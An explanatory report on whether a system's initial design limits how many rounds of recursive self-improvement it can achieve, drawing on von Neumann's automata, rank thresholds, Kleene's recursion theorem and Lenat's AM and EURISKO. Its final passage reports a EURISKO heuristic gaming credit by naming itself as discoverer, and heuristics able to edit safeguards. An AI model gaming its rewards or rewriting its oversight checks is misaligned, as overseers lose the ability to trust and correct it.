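# Is the depth of recursive self-improvement fixed by a system's initial design?

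## What depth means in recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself or builds a successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and so would design even better ones. The philosopher Chalmers describes the expected result in *The Singularity* as an explosion, with each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. Good's argument gives a reason to expect a first step but leaves open how many steps follow. Improvement might stall after three rounds because of how people built the first machine, or it might continue until energy ran short, and the two cases could look the same early on.

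The seed is the first system in a process of recursive self-improvement, as its designers built it. A successor is the next system, either a rewritten version of the old one or a separate machine. The lineage is the seed and all its successors. The word "seed" comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits with the idea of a "seed AI" whose self-improvement expands its capacity to improve as well as its performance at tasks. *recursive self improvement*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, reserves the term for systems that people design for this purpose. In this report, a system that starts a lineage by accident also counts as its seed.

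The "self" in recursive self-improvement can be read loosely. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that most of the original code will be gone after enough rewriting, and suggests thinking of the process as one system creating a different system that better achieves the same goals. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, likewise use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself.

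### When the improver itself improves

Yampolskiy calls self-improvement recursive when each new version of a system must be better than the last at producing future versions. He separates this from ordinary self-improvement, such as an evolutionary algorithm tuning a program's parameters while the algorithm itself doesn't change, and from mere self-modification, such as a virus rewriting its code to escape detection. Engineering a faster type of memory might count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory doesn't.

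Current systems are often borderline cases of recursive self-improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes a system that revises an answer and then forgets the revision, a system that carries a change into later work, and a system that changes how it generates, judges or accepts later changes. The paper calls only the last recursive development. A coding agent that rewrites its own orchestration code (the program that tells the underlying model what to do next) has made a lasting change, but whether that change is recursive depends on how it affects the agent's next rewrite. A higher benchmark score isn't enough to show this.

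Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, turns the distinction into a measurement. Let $W_t(q)$ be the least work that system number $t$ in the lineage needs to make an improvement of size $q$ over itself. The next system shows "positive recursive gain" if its predecessor helped produce it and

$$W_{t+1}(q) < W_t(q),$$

so that a comparable further improvement has become cheaper. It also qualifies if it can make a larger improvement than its predecessor could with the same work and information. Sunehag calls a chain of such gains recursive improvement.

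The comparison needs an evaluator, meaning the test, judge or proof requirement that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. Sunehag holds one evaluator fixed along the whole chain. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement", which describes nearly all of the work they surveyed. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Both choices are reasonable, but letting a lineage rewrite its own test gives it more freedom to develop while making it harder to tell whether its tenth change is an improvement.

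### Counting rounds

The depth of a lineage is the number of successive rounds in which it still produces a better improver. Yampolskiy similarly proposed classifying self-improving software by how many fundamental improvements it can make. The most trivial system can make one. Others might make many before reaching an upper bound, and it remains an open question whether any could continue indefinitely. Sunehag uses "depth" differently, to mean the least computation needed to produce a result from a near-shortest description of it.

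That classification is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where Yampolskiy says that a truly recursive system would be capable of open-ended improvement. If recursive improvement is endless by definition, a lineage that stops after fifty rounds was never recursive, and we can't ask how deep its recursion went. It is better to treat "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims, as Chen and colleagues do. Under that distinction, a lineage that stops at depth two has still improved recursively.

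Depth differs from height, which is the level of ability a lineage finally reaches. Suppose a lineage keeps producing better improvers forever, but each gain is half the previous one. Its depth is unlimited, yet its total gain never exceeds twice the first. Another lineage could make one enormous gain and stop, reaching a much greater height with a depth of one. Yampolskiy gives an example of a short run, in which a program that optimizes other programs for speed is applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, then stop improving after a few more passes. If the gains multiply, the first two together come to less than 24%.

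Speed is also distinct from depth. Sunehag notes that adding people and machines can accelerate progress in calendar time even while each comparable advance takes more total work. GitHub, the code-hosting service, recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier. A surge like that can bring the next AI model sooner without making any model more efficient at producing improvements. Efficiency also depends on whose work one counts. An agent that writes training code may reduce the researcher hours behind each improvement but increase the computation, in which case it is a better improver than the old system only when measured in researcher hours.

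This measurement limits how many times a lineage can reduce the work needed for an improvement of fixed size, because work comes in whole steps and any successful run takes at least one. If the seed needs 1,000 steps to make that improvement, its lineage can reduce the number at most 999 times. In general, the limit is $W_0(q) - 1$ reductions. So no lineage, whatever its seed, can go on forever just by making the same improvement in fewer steps. Sunehag rightly concludes that a longer chain must improve in some other way, for instance by making larger improvements in the same number of steps.

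### Design, resources and physics

People who say that self-improvement must end may mean any of three things, and the arguments for one do little for the others.

People who say that recursive self-improvement must end may mean that physics ends it, which is surely true. Yampolskiy notes that the speed of light and quantum noise limit computation, and that the supply of matter limits how much computing hardware anyone can build. A bounded amount of matter can hold only finitely many distinct programs, so the chain must end if each successor has to be strictly better than the last by a fixed standard. But Yampolskiy thinks these limits are probably very far off, so they are almost no help in predicting whether a lineage will stall next year.

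They may mean that self-improvement stops when resources run short. Genewein and colleagues list a shortage of good training data and a demand for money, chips and energy that outgrows supply. The lineage has some control over these shortages. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models compute, data, energy and capital as quantities that change with capability, so a more capable system may bring in more of them. It treats the thermodynamic and engineering limits on energy use as a separate bound.

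The remaining claim, and the one at issue here, is that the way people first built the seed fixes the number of rounds, however much data and hardware the system later receives. To deny this is to say that a lineage has unbounded potential depth. A program that prints the whole numbers in order has no last number written into it, though every computer that runs it will eventually break or run out of memory. In the same sense, a seed could have unbounded potential depth without anything ever becoming infinitely intelligent.

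One way to tell a design limit from a resource limit is to imagine giving a stalled lineage of systems more data and chips. If it starts improving again, resources were the limit. If it doesn't, and a lineage with a different initial design gets further with the same data and chips, the design was the limit.

In practice, a shortage of resources can be hard to separate from a limit in how a system works. Suppose a lineage of language models stops improving because it has used up the available text. People learn from far less text than language models do, and the forum writer bhauth, in the 2023 post *ai self improvement is possible*, takes this as a sign that humans use superior learning algorithms. A lineage able to find such an algorithm could have kept improving with the text it already had. The shortage stopped this lineage only because it couldn't redesign itself to need less text, and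 the question is whether that inability goes back to the seed. The bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues list also include both shortages of supplies and limits in how the systems work, such as the worry that systems trained on human abstractions cannot form new ones of their own. Genewein and colleagues regard the weight of each bottleneck as an open research question.

### bhauth's dilemma

The question of whether a system's initial design fixes the depth of its recursive self-improvement comes, in this form, from *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* (bhauth, 2023), a short LessWrong post published that June. The question rests on two ideas.

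Value drift is change in what an agent, or a lineage of agents, aims at over time. Adults want different things than children do, as *ai self improvement is possible* observes, and people go to college or have children even when someone has convinced them that doing so will change their values. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same useful means. Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, which tests the thesis with decision theory, lists self-preservation, preserving one's desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources as the usual examples. If the thesis holds, an agent that wants to cure diseases and an agent that wants to prove theorems both have a reason to become smarter.

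bhauth starts from the view that agents don't really maximize goals. They carry out adaptations, habits of behaviour that training or evolution gave them because those habits used to achieve something, and describing them as pursuing a goal is a convenient simplification. This applies to the goal of self-improvement as much as to any other. Now, creating a more intelligent agent "involves actions that are different at each step". It is easy to see why this would matter. An early round might consist of tidying up training code. A later one might call for new chips, for a better supply of data, or for dividing research among many specialized agents, all of which Genewein and colleagues count as routes to recursive improvement. A habit that produced the right behaviour in the first round has no particular reason to produce it in the fifth.

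So something has to keep each successive system trying to create more intelligent agents, even as the actions this requires change. In that case, bhauth thinks either instrumental convergence is correct and strong enough to maintain that goal throughout, or self-improvement has "a fixed depth set by the initial design" rather than unlimited potential. If the depth is fixed, AI might stop at roughly human level, because drift would limit humans and machines in a similar way.

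The step to human level also assumes that drift limits self-improvement in people, a hypothesis bhauth developed from an argument about the length of human childhood. A commenter, romeostevensit, doubted that drift would be the same in a wildly different architecture. bhauth replied that AI would probably resemble human minds in many ways, on different hardware. Someone could accept that every design has a fixed depth without knowing what that depth is.

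bhauth also raises a difficulty for the second option. Many humans do want to improve themselves. Some want to create a more intelligent but different self, and some want to build a separate agent smarter than they are. Human values drift a great deal, then, and the drive to improve, the disposition to go on making more capable successors, survives in at least part of the population. That is real evidence against the idea that drift always extinguishes it. It is also evidence from the very start of a lineage. No human has yet built a successor that went on to build another, so the human case can't show whether the wish would last for ten rounds.

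A third possibility is that designers give the seed a desire to build better successors for its own sake. If each successor inherited that desire, the lineage would continue whether or not agents with other goals converge on self-improvement.

Developers could also supply the drive from outside, as they do now. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. Claude doesn't need to want a successor for Anthropic to build one. Yampolskiy would call this indirect improvement at most, and on his 2015 account it would not count as self-improvement, since the human scientists remain unenhanced. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research and development system, which may include human researchers, as the thing that improves.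 On that view the seed is something like a laboratory, and bhauth's question becomes whether a laboratory keeps wanting better models as machines take over more of its decisions.

Selection could also sustain self-improvement if many variants exist and the ones that happen to produce more capable successors get copied more often. Most members of the lineage could then lose interest in improvement without ending it, as long as a few kept going and their descendants inherited the disposition. bhauth's argument concerns the psychology of a single line of agents, but a population may not need every agent to want to improve.

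More than one of these options can be true. Every member of a lineage might want a better successor, as instrumental convergence predicts, and the seed might still have built in some other limit. A lineage could also end by bad luck. Yampolskiy worries about small bugs that do no visible harm, pass from one generation to the next and build on each other until something breaks. Two copies of the same seed could then reach different depths, because the design would determine only how likely each number of rounds is.

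### How a lineage stops

A lineage may stop because it cannot find a better successor. Yampolskiy says the field's fundamental open problem is whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent something more capable than itself. A system may also grow too complicated to understand its own workings, and so lose an ability the seed had. More computing power may help if the search is merely long, but it won't help if the search does not cover the designs that would be better.

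A lineage of self-improving systems may stop improving because it cannot tell which successor is better. In Yampolskiy's example, one candidate plays better chess and the other plays better poker, and a general improver needs some way to choose between them. It must also test for abilities above its own. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if evaluation does not keep pace. The lineage might already have rejected a better successor, or it might accept a worse one and keep building on it.

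Or the system may no longer try to improve. It could design and recognize a better successor, but its drive to improve has faded, and it puts its effort into whatever it has come to value instead.

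## Von Neumann's threshold between declining and growing lineages

In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on automata, a word he used for both computing machines and living things. He pointed out that two obvious facts seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product plus rules for doing the work, so it ought to be more complicated than its product, and complexity should fall with each generation of machines building machines. But organisms produce organisms as complicated as themselves, and today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ancestors.

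Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death, concludes that an automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only make simpler automata. Above that minimum, an automaton can make others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

Below the critical size, the seed's design would limit the length of its lineage. If every machine has fewer parts than its parent, a seed of 500 parts can have at most 499 generations of descendants, however much material is available.

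Von Neumann called the quantity that falls or rises "complication" and admitted that the concept was vague. He meant how involved a thing's purposive operations are, or its "potentiality to do things", rather than how involved the thing itself is. A heap of a million parts therefore has very little complication. When he needed a number, he still counted parts, and guessed that the threshold was in the millions for things built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part. The figure depends on what counts as a part. He noted that if a whole organism counted as one part, there would be no problem left to solve.

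### A machine that builds from its own description

Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts included girders, muscles, organs that weld or cut, and switching elements modelled on neurons. The automaton could catch pieces that drifted into it, identify them and join them together.

Von Neumann had the machine reproduce by working from a written description rather than by inspecting and copying itself. Its parts connect in every direction, so it would be hard to keep track of which ones had already been inspected. The description was a chain of girders on which a side piece stood for one and a missing side piece for zero. He wrote $\phi(X)$ for the chain that describes how to build an automaton $X$.

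The machine has three working components. The constructor, $A$, reads any description $\phi(X)$ and builds $X$ from loose parts, using up the chain as it goes. The copier, $B$, turns any chain into two identical chains without interpreting it. The controller, $C$, switches the other two on in the right order. To reproduce, the combined machine starts with a description of itself, $\phi(A+B+C)$, and goes through three steps:

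1. $C$ starts $B$, which turns the description into two copies.
2. $C$ starts $A$, which consumes one copy and builds a new $A+B+C$.
3. $C$ attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

The offspring is a complete $(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)$ and can reproduce in the same way. Burks points out that the parent has given away its only description and can't reproduce again. If $B$ makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one.

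This works because the description never has to describe itself. If it did, it would have to contain a full copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. In his lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) stresses that the machine uses the description in two ways. $A$ decodes it, and $B$ copies it without decoding it. Cells do much the same, with ribosomes translating genetic text into proteins and polymerases duplicating DNA. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

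### How the description lets complexity grow

Von Neumann next added a fourth component, $D$, which could be any automaton. Suppose a random error alters the part of the description that covers $D$, so that it now describes $D'$. The parent works as before. But $A$ builds the offspring from the altered description and $B$ copies that description, so the offspring contains both $D'$ and the instructions for building it. Its own offspring will too.

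Offspring don't inherit errors in the parent's body, because $A$ builds them from the text alone. An error in the text for $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually leaves the offspring sterile. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be lethal, as they are in biology.

Since $A$ can build whatever the text specifies, the text can get longer without $A$ getting bigger. $D'$ may have more parts than $D$, and its successor more still. The parent's size has stopped being a ceiling on the offspring's size, and Rocha concludes that a rich enough language of description would in principle allow an endless variety of organisms. (A longer text may still contain no new information, which is a separate difficulty.)

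A family tree doesn't show whether a lineage works like this. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) compares two abstract systems in which every machine can be decoded from its tape, the equivalent of von Neumann's chain. In one system, the offspring's machine is built from the tape. In the other, it is copied directly from the parent's machine, and the tape is passed on without being used to build it. Telling the two apart requires an intervention, such as changing the tape and seeing whether the next machine changes.

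Growing complexity also differs from recursive self-improvement. $D$ could become arbitrarily elaborate while $A$, $B$ and $C$ stayed the same, in which case no generation would be better than the last at producing the next. A lineage of perfect copies can continue forever with a depth of zero. Von Neumann came closest to recursive self-improvement when he asked whether automata could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types. He promised definite positive answers about construction and self-reproduction, but said that this question first needed a clearer formulation, particularly of what "efficiency" meant.

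Even growth in complexity isn't automatic. Salzberg and Sayama, in *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* (2004), draw on a reappraisal by Barry McMullin, who credits von Neumann with showing that paths lead from simple machines to complicated ones. But a population might not follow those paths. Von Neumann later moved his machine onto a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed local rules. There it is so fragile that a parent and its offspring would probably wreck each other on contact. Estimates of its size run from 50,000 to 200,000 squares, and when Umberto Pesavento simulated a modified version, it required too much computation to complete even one cycle of reproduction. The review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) adds that von Neumann's example contains no source of variation, so it wouldn't evolve if left alone.

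Rocha thinks critics of this kind confuse the theory with its implementation, since redundancy like that in the genetic code could make the machine much sturdier. That seems right about the fragility, but it doesn't answer the other objection, because a sturdy machine that never varies still produces nothing new.

Replicators much simpler than von Neumann's have shown some growth. Salzberg and Sayama describe worm-shaped patterns whose average length increased over time, and loops that grew until they ran out of space, after which small loops took over again. Neither needed a constructor that could build anything described to it, so probably no single critical size separates decline from growth.

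### Counting the generations that remain

Von Neumann never worked out where his threshold lay. In *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a report on how to start a robot colony in space with the least cargo, Menezes and Kabamba (2008) note that he defined neither complexity nor degeneracy. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, from the same year, offers a computable version of the threshold. It starts from "generation rank". Below the threshold, this is the number of generations of working machines that can still follow.

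Menezes and Kabamba set out the definitions. There is a set of machines $M$, a set of resources $R$, and a rule $G$ that gives the outcome when a machine works on a resource. If machine $x$ uses resource $r$ to make $y$, then $y = G(x,r)$, and $y$ may be another machine or a useless object. The machines fall into nested sets:

$$M_0 = M, \qquad M_{i+1} = \{x \in M : G(x,r) \in M_i \text{ for some } r \in R\}.$$

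$M_1$ holds the machines that can make a machine, $M_2$ holds those that can make a machine that can make a machine, and so on. $M_\infty$ holds the machines that are in all of these sets. The rank of the whole system, $\rho$, is the first number at which the sets stop shrinking. A machine in $M_i$ but not in $M_{i+1}$ has rank $i$, while a machine in $M_\infty$ has the top rank, $\rho$, which is called the von Neumann rank threshold.

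*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) treats mathematical functions as machines that reproduce by being differentiated. Gitik observes that zero is the only polynomial that copies itself, and that the exponential function $e^t$ also does so because it is its own derivative. For a small example, we can apply this rule to just four functions and count any other result, including zero, as a failure.

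| Machine | Offspring | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| $2$ | $0$ (failure) | 0 |
| $2t$ | $2$ | 1 |
| $t^2$ | $2t$ | 2 |
| $e^t$ | $e^t$ | 3 |

The sets shrink until $M_3$ contains only $e^t$, so the threshold is 3. Below this threshold, the rank is the number of generations still to come. For example, the function $t^2$ has a child and a grandchild but no later descendants.

Below the threshold, a child's rank must be lower than its parent's. If a machine of rank 2 had a child of rank 2, the child would belong to $M_2$, which would put the parent in $M_3$ and make its rank at least 3. The same reasoning shows that a machine outside $M_\infty$ can never have a descendant inside it. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* concludes that in most cases reproduction strictly and irreversibly lowers rank, and that a machine can avoid this if and only if it meets the threshold. Even then,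 a machine with several resources to choose from could pick a bad one and have a doomed child.

Below the threshold, then, a lineage has a fixed maximum length, much as bhauth suggested for self-improvement. But the theorem is less informative than it sounds, because rank is defined as the number of generations available, so low-rank lineages must run out. Finding a machine's rank requires already knowing what it can build, what its offspring can build, and so on.

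A machine's rank also depends on the resources available to it. Suppose we add a second resource to the example that lets a function reproduce by integration as well (setting the constant to zero). Now $2$ can make $2t$, which can make $2$ again, so the line never has to end. The machine itself hasn't changed, though it was sterile before we added the resource. A low rank may therefore reflect a poor design or a missing resource, and we can't tell which from the rank alone.

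Design plainly matters in the case of a simulated robot arm. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in a later paper with the same title, studied an arm that assembles another arm by picking up and placing its components. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, the decline stopped. More components would not have helped an arm that couldn't sense its errors. The thresholds they computed agreed with the simulation both with and without error correction.

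None of these definitions requires offspring to be better than their parents, and $e^t$ keeps producing $e^t$ forever. One could add that requirement by counting an outcome as a success only when it is a better improver than its parent. Rank below the threshold would then be the greatest depth a lineage could still reach. But with finitely many possible designs, every such chain must end, so $M_\infty$ would be empty.

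### From self-reproduction to introspection

Copying a language model takes only one command, so Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different threshold for self-improving AI. They call it introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its own faults. They conjecture that only a system with this ability can keep modifying itself without human help, and that below the threshold errors accumulate and progress stalls.

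The mathematics comes from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result about what programs can do with their own text. Take any mechanical recipe $f$ that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that some program $e$ behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that program $e$ computes. In practice, this means a programmer can include the step "get my own source code" in any program, and some version of that program will carry out the step without anyone supplying the code from outside.

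The proof uses a text in the same two ways as von Neumann's machine. Let $d(u)$ be a program that feeds program $u$ its own text, treats the result as a new program, and runs it. Let $v$ be a program that takes $u$ and works out $f(d(u))$. Then $d(v)$ feeds $v$ its own text, gets $f(d(v))$ back, and runs that. So $d(v)$ behaves exactly like $f(d(v))$, and it is the program $e$ that the theorem requires. If $f$ turns each text $x$ into the program "print $x$", then $d(v)$ prints its own source code, and programmers call such a program a quine.

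To get an introspection program, let $f$ turn $x$ into a program that simulates $x$ for at most $T$ steps. The theorem then provides a program that simulates itself. The cutoff is necessary because some programs never stop, and the theorem doesn't cover a procedure that might run forever. Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator that scores the simulated run and a modifier that rewrites the program in response. The output is a successor, which can repeat the process on itself.

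Their equation for this combined program needs a small repair. They apply the theorem directly to the modification step. Taken literally, that gives a program that behaves the same before and after modification, so nothing has improved. They need to apply the theorem instead to a procedure that turns $x$ into a program that prints the modified version of $x$, which the theorem also covers.

### What the theorems establish

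Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any program, but their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. The lineage counts through all possible strings, shortest first, until it is storing the target program's text, and then outputs that text. For a target of 1,000 bits, the count could pass $10^{300}$ rounds. The target might also be a worse program than the seed, or one that can't modify itself at all. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a lineage can improve without limit, and a lineage with a demanding evaluator might never take this path.

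One step in the proof is more useful, because Zhang and colleagues show how a program can replace its own core on purpose, whereas a random change to the constructor, copier or controller in von Neumann's machine usually ends the lineage. The program stores the new core as inert data, hands control to it, and only then overwrites the old one. So a system's machinery for self-modification doesn't have to stay as its designers left it, and it would have to change for the system to get better at improving itself.

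They also prove a converse. If a finite system can make any chosen edit to any part of itself, computing each edit itself and without being given its own code, then it must contain a description of itself and the means to decode it. This is because such a system can also make the empty edit, which means reproducing its whole text unchanged. No finite text contains a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store a description and expand it.

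This result is sound for complete self-modification, but recursive self-improvement may not require that. A lineage could improve for many rounds by changing only some of its parts, and it could also build successors that are separate machines. Human engineers build language models without any usable description of their own brains. A model could likewise design a successor with a different architecture while knowing little about its own weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The theorem doesn't show that such a lineage would have to stop improving.

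Their third result is that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for all programs, a question about what they compute, unless the answer is the same for all of them. If an improvement means reaching a level of performance that some programs reach and others don't, any evaluator that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by judging only what happens within $T$ steps. Their construction becomes equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if the evaluator accepts only changes proven to be worthwhile.

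Undecidability can't explain why one lineage stops at round three and another at round three hundred, because it applies to both. A cautious evaluator can accept only the changes it can check. It will miss some good successors, but it may still find enough to keep the lineage going.

### How much of themselves current models can reach

Zhang and colleagues judge today's language models by four abilities: modelling themselves, simulating themselves, evaluating their own work and modifying themselves. They find that the models have each ability only in part, which they call "quasi-introspection". Larger models are better at predicting which questions they will get right. The evidence on self-simulation conflicts. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but a study of 21 models by Siyuan Song and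 colleagues found no such advantage when models reported on their own grammatical judgements. Self-evaluation is unreliable because a model's reflection can reinforce its mistakes. Gains from self-modification tend to level off after a few rounds.

They also point out that an agent may be able to rewrite the code around a language model but not the model itself, and that a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text the model can take in at once. Zhang and colleagues add that weights are numbers rather than symbols, so a model could use them to describe itself only approximately.

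The size and form of the weights seem a weaker obstacle than they suggest. A model's weights sit in a file as a finite string of bits, and a computer can copy that file exactly, piece by piece, just as von Neumann's copier duplicated a chain. An agent with access to the file has its own description in the plain sense, but it can't tell what changing a given weight would do. A complete description doesn't provide that understanding, since even a quine, a program that prints its own source code, has a perfect description of itself and never improves.

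Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They present the threshold as a conjecture about what sustained self-modification requires, and say that crossing it wouldn't guarantee better performance, which also depends on the evaluator, the modifier and the objective. On their view, the initial design determines which side of the threshold a lineage starts on, but not how far it gets from there. A system that starts below the threshold could still cross it later if developers give it its own weights and training code, though they would then say that its self-improvement still depends on people.

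## Whether a general learner can improve without limit

Zhang and colleagues look for the threshold of sustained self-improvement in a system's knowledge of itself. In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) looks for it in the ability to learn. He asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and calls this hypothetical level universality, by analogy with a property of computers. If such a level exists and a seed reaches it, the seed's way of learning will never stop its lineage from improving. If the seed falls short, the lineage will stall however much data and hardware it gets.

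A learner that can build its equal isn't necessarily universal. If people eventually build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI could build another as intelligent as itself, but as Hall points out, it wouldn't follow that either could build anything better. He also sets aside gains in speed. He expected ten years of hardware progress to make the same human-level software about 1,000 times faster, but the faster copy might still be unable to learn anything that the slower one couldn't learn eventually.

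### Running a program and finding it

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can read the description of any other computing machine and do whatever that machine would do. Ordinary computers with enough memory have the same ability, called computational universality. Each can run any program the others can, though perhaps more slowly. With enough memory and time, a computer from the 1970s could run a present-day language model. So the type of computer a seed runs on doesn't rule out any successor.

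But the seed still has to find the better program. A 100-bit program takes up about as much space as a twelve-letter word, yet there are $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$, strings of that length. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years, and useful programs are usually far longer than 100 bits. A learner therefore has to find the good programs without testing almost any of the others, and computational universality doesn't help it do that.

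### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall reports that many AI researchers considered it a mistake to think a machine could improve itself without limit, and called this the bootstrap fallacy. The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, had listed self-improvement as a topic to study. Over the next half century, researchers kept trying to build such systems, which repeatedly stalled at a disappointingly low level. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area chosen by their designers, while more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in.

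Animals seem to fit the same pattern. Cats teach their kittens to hunt, and chimpanzees learn many skills, but each species is clearly limited in the concepts it can form. A chimpanzee, for example, will never build an AI as intelligent as itself. Hall notes that one can say something similar about people, who learn language and much else in fixed childhood phases and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world.

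A list of systems that stopped improving is weak evidence that every possible learner must stop. Hall compares this reasoning to arguing that no machine can reproduce because no factory has ever built another by itself, an argument that fails because living cells reproduce. The list would be better evidence if the failures had a common cause that no design could avoid, so it matters why each system stopped.

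### AM and its missing heuristics

Hall says that two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, AM and EURISKO, came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

AM explored elementary mathematics, starting with 115 basic concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (Lenat 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). One heuristic was to make a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and always worked on the one with the highest rating.

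In one run, AM had just defined the divisors of a number. It used a heuristic for looking at extreme cases and collected numbers with very few divisors. It found that every number with exactly three divisors was a perfect square, and that the square roots of those numbers all had exactly two divisors. It raised its interest rating for both groups, and the person watching renamed the second group "Primes". AM could not prove anything, but it conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

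*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM made about 200 discoveries before it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. The proportion of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

Lenat first blamed AM's heuristics, which he had written for sets. AM had moved on to number theory but could not write new heuristics for it. Lenat and Brown also describe this as the program's apparent limit in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. But Johnson reports that when Lenat added some suitable heuristics by hand, the success rate rose only slightly.

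The second explanation concerns the language in which AM stored its ideas. Each concept was a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The test for a "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" and get another sensible concept. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat concludes that AM had been searching through small Lisp programs, and that it worked because so many of them happened to express useful mathematics. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Small changes to a long program rarely produce anything meaningful, so AM's method stopped working well.

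Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, found a more specific fault. The rule that gave AM its numbers replaced every item in a list with the same token, so all lists of three items became identical and could stand for the number three. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, points out that this rule recognized only a few built-in ways of changing a list. It produced strings of identical tokens, which had no structure it could work on, so AM used the rule only once.

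Haase draws a general lesson from this. If a program can only combine the concepts it started with, two at a time, then 100 concepts yield at most 10,000 ordered pairs for each way of combining them. To get further, the program must be able to combine its new concepts as well. This was a design limit, since more computing time would not have let the program use that rule a second time.

### EURISKO rewrites its own rules

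Lenat's remedy was to let the heuristics work on each other. He began EURISKO in 1976 by treating each heuristic as one more concept for the program to study and change. For years the results were terrible. Every heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, each often over a page of code, and changes to such large blocks nearly always broke them. Lenat gradually split these parts into many small labelled slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. After that, a good share of the changes produced sensible heuristics. EURISKO also began adding new kinds of slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

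Lenat gives an example of a heuristic about heuristics. EURISKO tried to generalize one of its rules by replacing an "and" in the rule's conditions with an "or". The new rule's conditions were met more often, but the rule was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which prohibited that kind of replacement, became a permanent part of the program.

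EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most players entered about 20 large ships. EURISKO simulated battles, drew design rules from the results, and arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, partly by reusing a 1981 heuristic that recommended nearly extreme designs.

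About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through EURISKO's results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%.

The program was much less successful at changing its own foundations. Lenat had made its control code editable so that the program could improve it, but its changes always caused bugs. He blamed its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. One new heuristic rose almost to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Since the heuristics could edit any safeguard, Lenat had to put a little code where they couldn't reach it.

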